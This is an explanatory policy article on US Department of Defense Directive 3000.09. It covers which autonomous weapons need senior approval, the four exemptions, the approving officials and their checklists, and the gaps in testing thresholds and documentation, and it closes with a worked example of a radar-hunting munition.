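# Senior Approval of Autonomous Weapons under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09

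## What is Directive 3000.09, and why does it ask for senior approval?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the Pentagon's internal policy on weapons that can find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed a replacement in January 2023. The policy covers a weapon from design and testing through to its use in war. Unusually, it also requires three named senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development starts, and three to approve them again before fielding, the point at which forces may use them in operations and not just in tests or exercises. This double approval is called the senior review. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a further update within 90 days, according to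 *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. No new text had been made public by early December, so the January 2023 rules are the latest known.

### A rule the department sets for itself

A directive is an order from the Pentagon's leadership to the rest of the Pentagon. Under the department's current rules, the *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), a directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority to the department's own components, which include the military departments, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands that run operations and the defense agencies. ("DoW" stands for Department of War, a second name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.) Only the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary may approve a directive on a subject like this one. Direction to the public or to other government agencies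 has to go into the Code of Federal Regulations instead.

The directive therefore binds only the department. Congress did not pass it, and it does not regulate a company that builds an autonomous drone on its own. The rules apply only when the Pentagon takes up the drone. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, gives a similar account in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), an annotated edition of the newer text. He describes the directive as guidance to internal components on what they must do about autonomy in weapons.

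The department's rules call for updating or canceling a directive within ten years of publication. Michael Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this deadline was one reason for the new version.

### Who picks the target

The directive classifies weapons by the role a person plays in choosing targets. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a short briefing for Congress, notes that the sophistication of the technology does not affect the classification.

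The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets ...". Selecting a target means identifying the individual target, or the specific group of targets, to attack. Gregory Allen's 2022 commentary for CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, uses the decades-old Israeli Harpy drone to show that ordinary software, with no machine learning, can be enough to make a weapon autonomous. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for emissions that match a stored library of enemy radars. When it detects a match, it homes in on the source and attacks without needing a person to approve the strike.

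An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself, but is designed to let operators stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A familiar example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980. According to Horowitz, a person normally controls the gun directly, but when more missiles or aircraft arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. Navy ships have used the Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

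The department intends a semi-autonomous weapon system to engage only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. One example is the AIM-120, a fire-and-forget missile carried by US fighter aircraft. The pilot chooses the enemy aircraft, and the missile steers itself to it. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. Missiles that lock on only after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker, when it switches on, will have only the selected targets in view.

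Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which means a discrete set of targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a model of tank. An operator who sends a missile against a certain formation has selected the targets, but if the missile is sent to attack any tank of a certain model that it comes across, the missile selects the targets and is therefore autonomous.

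### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Every weapon under the directive, including semi-autonomous ones, must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Scharre notes that the 2023 revision kept this wording, and that it has been a central part of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons.

The directive does not define "appropriate". The US government explained at those talks in August 2018, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), that the word is flexible on purpose. The right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions within one weapon. Sometimes less human involvement is more appropriate. The government's examples were the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot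 air defense missiles, which can strike incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than any human gunner could.

The government also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who reflexively approves whatever strike the machine recommends has control of the weapon but exercises little judgment. A machine can also take control from a person and still do what that person intends, as when an Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. On this view, people can exercise their judgment early, through the limits they put on a weapon. For example, a commander might confine an autonomous weapon to the grounds of an enemy headquarters, which would resemble firing artillery at an area that is itself a lawful target.

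Horowitz takes the idea further with an imagined air-to-air missile that uses AI to recognize its targets where communications have failed. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on its seeker, looks for a target and destroys it. Nobody can call it back. Horowitz finds human judgment at two points, both before the missile has found a target. The standard does not require a person to approve each shot, so it allows such a strike even though no person judged the particular aircraft the missile hits.

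The 2018 paper was also a negotiating document. The United States was arguing against "human control" as the term for the debate and against new international standards, and a flexible word suited both aims. The paper still represents the government's own reading, and the Congressional Research Service was still quoting it in March 2026. But a standard so flexible rules out very little by itself, so a great deal depends on who applies it. Scharre made a similar complaint in late 2019 in *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons?*, an article on the defense technology news site C4ISRNET. He said the directive gives the department a process for thinking through such weapons and reviewing them, but no overarching policy on autonomy and human control.

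### Neither a ban nor a "human in the loop"

The directive neither prohibits autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve each attack, though many people, including some senior officers, have thought it does one or the other. The confusion comes partly from a popular shorthand, described by the Congressional Research Service, in which a human is "in the loop" with a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" with a supervised one, and "out of the loop" with a fully autonomous one. The directive does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz says the omission was intentional.

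Allen collected examples of the mistaken belief that policy required a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said that a human had to be involved in any decision to use lethal effects against a person, and that he thought this was well within current policy. A news outlet reported it as official policy. Pelini's error mattered in practice because some of the defensive uses he believed were forbidden are exempt even from the senior review.

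The US commitment to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons comes from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which is separate from Directive 3000.09. It covers actions critical to a president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

Horowitz also calls it a myth that the directive limits research, prototyping and experiments. He is right that senior review does not limit them, because it begins only when a weapon is about to enter formal development. But he slightly overstates the point when he says that nothing in the directive regulates these activities. The directive covers design, development and testing as well as fielding, so its general standards apply while engineers are still working on a weapon.

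### The checks every weapon faces

All American weapons, autonomous or not, go through ordinary checks, including decision points in the acquisition system that a program must pass before it can proceed. For a major program, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review, at the end of the phase in which engineers mature the technology and reduce its risks.

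The directive also sets testing requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whether or not they need senior review. Developmental tests check a system against its design requirements, and operational tests check whether it works for its users in realistic conditions. Testers must look for unanticipated behavior and try the weapon against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. When the software changes after the initial operational tests, they must check that the change has not degraded critical safety features.

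The department's lawyers also conduct a legal review before it acquires any weapon, to establish that the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Any weapon that forces could not use lawfully, autonomous or not, would fail this review.

Under the directive, senior approvals are "supplementary" to the requirements in other policies. Horowitz calls the reviews a simple checklist based on existing rules. Allen, writing about the 2012 version, called the process "incredibly rigorous" and counted 11 requirements, each of which demanded considerable evidence. These views are closer than they sound, because a competent weapons program should meet most of the criteria anyway, but it is hard to get two under secretaries and one of the country's two most senior military officers to sign a statement that a new kind of weapon meets them. A military service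 that wants the weapon cannot approve it alone. It must also convince officials responsible for the whole department's policy and for the joint force.

### Why the 2012 drafters wanted it

The stated aim of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. An accidental attack on civilians or friendly troops is a clear example. The United States explained in 2018 that even an attack on an authorized target can qualify if the facts change between the authorization and the strike, for example because the two sides agree to a cease-fire.

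The directive lists many possible causes of failure, including human error, faulty code, jamming, decoys, enemy cyberattacks and unforeseen battlefield situations. The Federation of American Scientists reproduced the list in a note published the week after the directive came out. These are mostly engineering concerns, and the list does not include the moral question of whether a machine should ever make the choice to kill.

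Some of the worry came from experience. According to the 2018 paper, the working group studied how the department had used autonomy, what it had learned, and how it might use autonomy later. The paper cites studies of accidents in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft. According to those studies, such failures often come from operator error, which better training and closer adherence to procedure could prevent. This helps explain why the directive covers training and clear controls as well as hardware and software.

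The department was also under pressure to use more autonomy. In the summer of 2012 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions". The directive allowed for this but added a senior review. The United States later said the review was meant to apply military, acquisition, legal and policy expertise to new types of weapons before the department uses them.

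Bob Work, who became deputy secretary in 2014, told C4ISRNET that the directive was more descriptive than prescriptive. He said it described the autonomous weapons the Pentagon already had and exempted new proposals that resembled them from the new process. He also said it applied only to weapons that existed in 2012, which cannot be right, because the 2012 text required senior approval for weapons outside the listed categories. But he was right that the directive left familiar uses of autonomy in the ordinary system and sent unfamiliar ones to senior officials.

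In the remarks C4ISRNET published, neither Work nor Scharre explained why the drafters chose three signatures or two rounds of approval. The directive's text suggests a reason for the two rounds. Officials can review only a design and its test plans before formal development, but they can review test results before fielding.

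## Which weapons need senior approval, and which are exempt?

Every autonomous weapon that the directive covers needs senior review unless it fits one of four exemptions or an earlier approval already covers it. The 2023 text presents this rule as a one-page flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The chart starts when someone proposes a weapon, or a modification of an existing one, for formal development or fielding. Three questions each cover one exemption, and another covers both the fourth exemption and earlier approval. A yes to any of these questions keeps the program in the ordinary acquisition system. If every answer is no, the weapon goes to the senior officials. If they refuse, the chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

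A prototype still has to go through the chart if it is put into operational use, because the definition of fielding covers every acquisition route and explicitly includes such prototyping efforts. Purely experimental work does not need the review. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, a news report on the 2023 revision, cited the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's uncrewed ships Sea Hunter and Overlord as examples of programs that were still experimental at the time.

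### What the directive leaves out

The chart takes for granted that the directive applies to the weapon, so a program office has to settle that point beforehand. The scope is wide. It takes in lethal and non-lethal force, and both kinetic force (a bullet or a blast) and non-kinetic force (such as radio jamming). It includes armed aircraft, vehicles and ships with or without people aboard, as well as guided munitions that can select targets automatically. But the directive does not apply to:

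- cyberspace capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided or wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

Most of these are easy to understand. An unguided shell cannot select a target, and a soldier who steers a wire-guided missile has already chosen one. An unarmed surveillance drone does not attack. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that several other policies already governed cyber capabilities and that the department saw no need to add another requirement. Mines are the most surprising item on the list, because a mine attacks whatever sets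 it off without an operator taking part. The directive gives no reason for leaving them out.

A weapon that is exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's standards for testing, training, controls and human judgment. A weapon excluded from the directive does not have to meet those standards, but the department's other rules still apply to it.

The directive binds only the Pentagon, so it does not cover other agencies' weapons either. *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed*, a critique by Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, notes that the directive does not apply to the CIA and that no government-wide policy covers autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control.

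### Purely semi-autonomous weapons

A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if the department does not intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode. The exemption applies to any kind of force, so it covers both guided bombs and jammers if an operator selects the targets.

Many weapons have several modes, and a weapon with any autonomous mode cannot use the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, though it may still qualify for another. The automatic modes of the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot qualify, as Breaking Defense explained, because crews use them to defend against large salvos of fast-moving threats. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, his annotated edition of the directive, cites both weapons as examples of systems with several modes, but his conclusion that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through the review is too strong. Weapons with only semi-autonomous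 modes never need senior review, so the Congressional Research Service is also imprecise when it describes the review as a requirement for "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems".

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends a weapon to be used, not on what the weapon can do. A drone whose software can find and attack targets without help still counts as semi-autonomous if the service that owns it intends operators to select every target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) warns that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only by doctrine and policy.

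### Supervised defense of people, bases and machines

Two exemptions cover operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and both allow only materiel (equipment) targets. Scharre gives aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles as examples. Attacks on these targets can still kill people. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot of vagueness" in an exemption that rules out human targets but would allow an attack on tanks, which usually have people inside.

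One of the two exemptions covers the defense of installations and platforms with people on them. The weapon must be used for "local defense", to intercept attacks that are time-critical or large enough to saturate the defenses. A human operator is likely to be too slow in these situations. A supervised weapon that searches for enemy tanks does not qualify, even if the commander describes the mission as protecting a base, because it is neither local nor intercepting an attack.

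The 2023 text allows "networked defense", in which a weapon can protect people elsewhere. For example, a launcher in one place can protect a base in another, which the 2012 exemption did not allow. According to Breaking Defense, a weapon may therefore keep firing when its network link fails, even if no supervisor is on site, but the directive contains no such provision. Its definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires a design that lets operators end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, and a weapon that its operators cannot reach hardly meets that requirement. However, the definition concerns the design, and the directive does not specify how reliable the link must be.

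The other exemption covers the defense of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The vehicle must be operationally deployed, but Scharre notes that this exemption lacks the limits to local defense and to time-critical or saturation attacks. Oddly, a gun that selects its own targets under an operator's supervision can therefore be exempt when it defends a deployed robot ship against a single enemy boat approaching slowly. The exemption for crewed platforms would not cover the same gun defending a crewed ship against that boat, because one slow boat is neither a time-critical attack nor a saturation attack.

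The scope of the exemption for uncrewed vehicles depends on what counts as "defending" them. Kallenborn argued that almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could count as defending the drone. His example was a robot dog with an autonomous cannon, which might wander near a tank formation and fight it without senior approval. The example leaves out the condition that an operator must be able to stop the dog. But the directive does not limit how far a vehicle may go from friendly lines and still count as defending itself.

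### Non-lethal force against equipment

The last exemption is for autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets, in accordance with the department's separate directive on non-lethal weapons. This is the only exemption that allows an autonomous weapon to work without an operator who can intervene, but it permits much less force than the others. In the flow chart's version, the weapon must "only" apply force of this kind, so a drone that jams radars and also carries a warhead to attack them would not be exempt unless another exemption covered the warhead.

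Because of the four exemptions, senior officials review a much smaller group of weapons than the term "autonomous weapons" suggests. Any autonomous weapon that selects people as targets needs the review, even if an operator supervises it and its force is non-lethal. So does one that uses lethal or kinetic force to attack equipment rather than to defend something. A defensive weapon also needs the review if it uses such force and operators cannot stop it. Even a supervised gun that guards an unstaffed depot needs the review, because the exemption for installations covers only those with personnel, and the exemption for vehicles does not cover a depot.

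### When a weapon changes

A senior approval can cover later versions of the same weapon, which then need no new review. A later version must pass both rounds of review if it differs substantially from the approved one in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected adversary countermeasures, and the difference puts it outside the scope of what the officials approved.

If officials have approved a munition that hunts ship-mounted radars on the open sea, any one of several changes could be enough to require a new senior approval. New recognition software would change the algorithms, and a version that attacks missile launchers would change the targets. A version for use along a crowded coast would face a different environment, and using the munition to protect a convoy instead of to open a raid would change the mission. If the enemy has learned to use decoy transmitters,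 a new version would face different countermeasures even if its sensor and warhead stayed the same.

The directive does not define "substantially", so in practice, whether a later version of a weapon needs new approval must depend on how the original approval was worded. An approval for "naval radars in any theater" would cover many later versions, while an approval for one class of radar in one sea would cover few. The officials who write the approval therefore partly decide how often the weapon will return to them for review.

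Software makes the problem harder, because the directive expects it to change. Testers must confirm that an AI weapon's algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data, and before fielding, the senior officials must verify that engineers could correct unintended behavior in time. Requiring three signatures for every update would make quick correction impossible. The directive instead requires appropriate further testing after any change made since the initial operational tests, and a new senior review only if the difference is substantial. The Congressional Research Service gives machine learning as an example of what can trigger further testing. The directive does not specify how much retraining amounts to a substantial change in an algorithm, so a weapons program could make many modest updates without anyone deciding that, together, they had produced a different weapon.

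If a service turns an existing weapon that has never been through the senior review into an autonomous weapon, it needs the review unless an exemption applies. For example, this rule applies if a service has flown a remotely piloted armed drone for years and then adds software that lets the drone choose whom or what to attack.

Exemptions can lapse too, because they depend on how the department intends to use a weapon. Under the directive, a commander needs specific approval to aim a defensive system at targets it was never meant for. The combatant commanders, who run operations in the field, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. They must also use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. This second duty matters when an unmodified weapon moves to a new environment, because the rule on earlier approvals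 refers to modified versions and variants.

### Who decides which rule applies

The organization that owns the program first decides whether a weapon needs senior approval. This is not explicit in the directive, but it follows from the requirement that the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of defense agencies and field activities submit any weapon that needs approval to the senior officials. Requests go to the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

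A program office that is unsure whether its weapon needs senior approval can turn to the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, a body of officials from across the department that prepares the reviews. The group advises services and agencies on this question when they ask. Scharre writes that under the old directive it was not clear where to take it. The group does not make the decision, and the directive contains no procedure for it to examine a weapon whose owner has not asked. The Under Secretary for Policy has general oversight of autonomous weapons and might raise the matter, but would first have to know about the weapon.

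The department's main safeguard against missed reviews is a written record. The directive tells the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to make sure that acquisition guidance requires programs to document any determination that a weapon fits one of the four exemptions. Programs should do this before formal development and again before fielding, whichever acquisition route they use. Scharre compares the requirement to a box to check, which makes a program ask whether its weapon needs review and so makes it less likely that the weapon skips review by mistake.

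The directive requires the record to contain only the determination itself. To show that a supervised defensive weapon is exempt, a program would have to state at least what the weapon protects, what it fires at and how an operator can stop it. The directive does not require the program to send the record to the senior officials or the working group.

The documentation rule also covers only some of the ways to avoid a review. It applies to the four exemptions but does not mention decisions that the directive excludes a system altogether or that an earlier approval still covers a modified weapon. Other acquisition paperwork may record those decisions, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it. This gap especially weakens the modification rule, because "substantially" leaves so much to judgment and the program making that judgment has an interest in avoiding delay.

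### Five clear cases

**A ship's Phalanx gun is exempt from senior approval.** Its automatic mode makes it an autonomous weapon, so it cannot use the semi-autonomous exemption. But it meets every condition of the exemption for crewed platforms because an operator supervises it, it targets missiles and aircraft, and it defends a crewed ship against time-critical or saturation attacks. On a deployed uncrewed ship, the gun could use the exemption for uncrewed vessels, as long as someone could still stop it remotely. Neither exemption would apply if the Navy developed a version that selected people on passing boats as targets.

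**A fire-and-forget missile is exempt.** The pilot selects the AIM-120's target, so the missile is semi-autonomous. It would not be exempt if it had a mode in which it flew to an area and picked an aircraft for itself. Horowitz's imagined missile, which looks for its own target where communications have failed, would need senior review before development and again before fielding, because it is autonomous and lethal and nobody can call it back.

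**A drone that only jams enemy radars is exempt from senior review.** It may choose which radars to jam without an operator, but it directs non-lethal, non-kinetic force at equipment. If the drone counted as an unarmed platform because it has no warhead, it would fall outside the directive, so it would still not need senior review and would also be free from the directive's testing standards. The effects must be non-lethal too, so a jammer that the department intended to use to make crewed aircraft crash would be much harder to fit under the exemption.

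The directive does not cover mines, so a mine program does not have to go through the flow chart or find and document an exemption under the directive. The glossary does not define "mine", which could matter for a weapon that waits like a mine and then pursues its target, but not for an ordinary device that explodes when a vehicle passes over it.

**A munition that searches an area for any radar to attack needs the review.** The Israeli Harpy is the standard example, and Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons doesn't apply because the operator chooses an area and a class of target, not a specific target group. The other exemptions don't apply either. Radars are materiel, but the munition attacks them with an explosive, and it is not defending a base, a ship or a vehicle. If an operator sent the munition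 against one known radar, and it had no mode for finding others, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt.

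## Who must approve a weapon, and what must they verify?

The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second, before fielding. Each review has its own list of seven points for the officials to verify. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the procedure if the military need is urgent.

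### The officials

The Under Secretary for Policy is the Pentagon's senior civilian adviser on strategy and on defense relations with other countries. Under the 2023 directive, this official also approves the department's position on selling autonomous weapons abroad. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering leads the department's work on new technology and oversees the standards for developmental testing. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment is responsible for buying and maintaining weapons. The Vice Chairman, the country's second most senior military officer, represents the armed forces as a whole, not just the service that wants the weapon.

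Until 2018 one under secretary handled both research and acquisition, and under the 2012 directive that official took part in both reviews. As Scharre explains, the department then split the job, and the 2023 directive assigns each successor one review. The division is sensible, because the first review mostly concerns a design and the second concerns a product that forces are about to receive. But the official who accepted the test plan in the first review does not have to sign at the second, when the test results are available.

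All three officials must agree, and the directive has no procedure for settling a disagreement, so any one of them can stop a weapon. In a public interview transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), Horowitz called the double approval "a huge bureaucratic lift" and offered it as proof that the department takes safety seriously. The difficulty can also discourage programs. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, reports that some Pentagon leaders had treated the original review as a de facto barrier to building autonomous systems.

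The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight have passed realistic tests, and the General Counsel coordinates the legal review. Both can influence the decision through the evidence they supply, but neither signs the approval or has a veto under the directive.

The directive's wording suggests that a finished weapon bought from a foreign manufacturer would need only the second review, although it does not address that case directly. The officials would then first see the weapon after its design was settled.

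### The two lists

The table sets out the points in the 2023 text, with related ones side by side.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment, given how they are likely to plan for and use the weapon | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow such judgment, as well as careful and lawful use |
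| Limits on an engagement | The weapon completes engagements within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intend; otherwise it stops or gets further input from an operator | No separate point |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and the planned method of use account for these risks | No separate point |
| Failures | The design, including its safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity, minimizes the probability and consequences of failures | These protections are in place, and so is a system for noticing changes in the environment, data or use that could cause failures |
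| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability in realistic conditions, to a sufficient standard | Tests assess the weapon in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior |
| AI, if the weapon has any | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethical principles and its strategy for responsible AI | Use of the AI will be consistent with the principles and the strategy |
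| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |
| Training and doctrine | No separate point | Operators and commanders have, and use, adequate training and doctrine that explain what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do |
| Controls | No separate point | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and turn its functions on and off |

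The second review mostly requires evidence of what was accepted as a design or a plan in the first. Before development, engineers can show the officials a drawing of a control panel and explain how it would help an operator decide. Before fielding, the officials need to know that operators have used the panel and could make the decisions that the concept assumes. The legal review changes similarly. Lawyers looking at a design can ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, but they cannot yet know how accurate it will be.

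The AI requirement changes less. Even before fielding, the officials verify that use of the AI "will be" consistent with the department's principles, which is still a prediction. The five principles, adopted in 2020, are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability requires, among other things, that the relevant personnel understand how engineers developed the weapon and can audit its data sources. Governability requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", which is hard to achieve for a missile that nobody can contact after launch. A military service might argue that automatic shutdown is enough, or that it could withdraw the remaining missiles from use. The directive does not settle whether either would meet the requirement.

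Two subjects in the first list, the limits on an engagement and the risks to non-targets, are not separate points in the second. The directive's general standards still require tests to provide confidence that a weapon stays within its limits, and the officials would presumably look at the results. But they don't have to make a separate finding before fielding that the finished weapon spares non-targets.

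Scharre considers the requirement about non-targets an important addition, because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. The requirement covers both the weapon's design and its planned use. A seeker that sometimes mistakes trucks for missile launchers might be tolerable in an empty desert but not on a highway. The requirement appears only in the list for the first review, so it does not apply in that form to weapons exempt from senior review, though the law of war still protects civilians.

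Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the directive's new definition of an unintended engagement might leave out a strike that hit its intended target but also damaged civilian infrastructure nearby. The 2023 definition covers force "against" unintended persons or objects, while the earlier one covered force "resulting in damage" to them. However, the full definition still includes collateral damage beyond what is consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent.

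### How safe is safe enough?

Neither list contains a maximum error rate or a minimum number of tests. The test plan must meet a "sufficient standard", training must be "adequate", and engineers must be able to reprogram the weapon with "sufficient rapidity". The officials must also verify that the design minimizes failures. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and notes that it does not mean "never engaging targets". The officials therefore decide how much risk to accept for a given military benefit.

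An official could call either 100 or 1,000 trials without a mistake sufficient without contradicting the directive, although the two results rule out very different error rates. Suppose testers give a radar-hunting munition 100 chances to attack a civilian radar by mistake, and it never does. If the trials are independent and resemble real combat, the true error rate could still be almost 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If forces then launched 200 of the munitions, and each came across one civilian radar, an error rate of 3 percent would produce about six mistaken attacks. After 1,000 trials without a mistake, the highest compatible rate would fall to about 0.3 percent, or less than one expected mistake in 200 launches.

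The directive requires testing to be "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of interference by an unauthorized party. A weapon with a large warhead should therefore face a harder test than one that can only damage a single antenna. This is a good reason not to write one error rate into a directive that covers everything from small drones to long-range missiles. However, the requirement does not specify how officials should set the rate for a particular weapon.

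The directive has the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee work to establish "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Scharre expected this work to help determine how safe an autonomous weapon must be to be approved. Such thresholds could make decisions more consistent, but the directive does not make approval depend on meeting them. The under secretary is also not among the officials who must approve a weapon before fielding, when test results are available.

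Human Rights Watch also objected to the phrase "sufficient confidence", which is what testing, training and doctrine must provide for every weapon under the directive. The 2012 text said these measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated. Scharre agrees that the new requirement is softer. The change is defensible because no series of tests can guarantee how a weapon will behave against an enemy who is trying to fool it, so testers could not meet the old standard. But someone must decide how much confidence is sufficient, and for a weapon under senior review, the same officials who must approve it make that decision.

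The testing point in the second list is even weaker if read literally. It requires tests to "assess" the weapon's performance, and a test that revealed poor performance would meet that requirement. The officials could still refuse the weapon, because they must also verify that it has protections that minimize failures. But the wording means that a completed test report is not enough by itself, and somebody has to judge whether the results are good enough.

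### How a request reaches the officials

Horowitz explained in the CSIS interview that a request reaches the Under Secretary for Policy through the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which the Pentagon had merged by January 2024 with the office that leads the policy staff's part in budgeting. The under secretary then considers the request with the other two officials.

Preparing the decision is the job of the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The Under Secretary for Policy appoints its chair and approves its charter. Its other members represent:

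- the under secretaries for Acquisition and Sustainment and for Research and Engineering
- the General Counsel
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer
- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation
- the Joint Staff's directorates for strategy, communications and cyber, and force structure
- the legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs

Every member of the group must be a federal employee or a service member on active duty, which excludes contractors. The military services have no seats of their own, which keeps a weapon's owner from judging it, though the group probably depends on the owner for much of its information.

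The group advises on whether a weapon needs review and, during a review, helps the officials consider all of the department's interests. If a service or agency asks, the group can also help identify a weapon's potential problems and suggest how to address them. A service could use this advice to fix a weak test plan before three of the Pentagon's most senior officials see it. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that the group would gather the information senior leaders need and "put the paper package together".

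The working group cannot approve or reject a weapon, and the directive does not give it power to order tests. Breaking Defense, in its first report on the 2023 text, mistakenly wrote that the senior-level review would "come in the form of" the working group, but the same article quotes Horowitz as saying that the senior reviewers are "ultimately making the call".

Even so, a group that assembles the evidence can influence a decision. Under secretaries do not have time to study radar signatures or software logs, so they are likely to rely on the group's account of which problems are serious. Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the group's usefulness would depend a lot on who sat on it, because the questions are complex, highly technical and often dependent on context. Kahn also cited recurring worries about whether the department has enough technically trained people.

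The directive sets no deadline for a review and does not require the officials to write down their reasons. Without a deadline, an official could delay a weapon for months without formally refusing it. The directive tells the Under Secretary for Policy to issue guidance on how to carry it out, and that guidance could fill both gaps.

### A radar-hunting munition in both reviews

Imagine the Air Force wants a munition that finds and destroys air-defense radars. A commander marks an area on a map, and an aircraft launches the munition toward it. The munition searches for up to two hours, looking for signals that match a library of enemy radar signals. It then uses a camera and image-recognition software to confirm that it has found a radar vehicle, and attacks. Operators can contact it by radio, but the enemy will probably jam the link. Like the Harpy, this munition falls outside every exemption.

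By the first review, the Air Force has built and flown prototypes and wants to begin formal development. The directive does not divide the seven points among the officials, so each official must be satisfied with all seven. Their jobs suggest which points each would examine most closely.

The Under Secretary for Policy would need a clear account of how commanders would use the munition, including who may mark a search area and what that person must know about it. A commander who has checked the area for airports and friendly units before the launch has exercised much more judgment than one who marks half a province using last month's intelligence. The under secretary would also need the preliminary legal review and an explanation of how the image-recognition software will comply with the AI principles.

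The engineering evidence would matter most to **the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering**. The Air Force would have to show what the munition does when the radio signal matches an enemy radar but the picture does not. It would also have to explain how the munition determines its position when the enemy jams satellite navigation, because the munition needs its position to detect that it has left its search area. When the munition reaches its time or area limit, it must stop or obtain further input from an operator. If the radio link is jammed, it has to stop, perhaps by disarming itself and diving into empty ground. The test plan should include decoys, false signals and radars that switch off when they detect a threat.

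**The Vice Chairman** would be well placed to ask about the radars of the other services and allies. Army air defense batteries, Navy ships and allied forces all transmit signals, and an ally may operate the same model of radar as the enemy. The Air Force would need to show that the other services and allies could supply current information about their radars, and that planners could keep friendly forces out of the search area. It would also need to show why the joint force needs a weapon that chooses which radars to attack, when existing missiles can already attack radars an operator selects.

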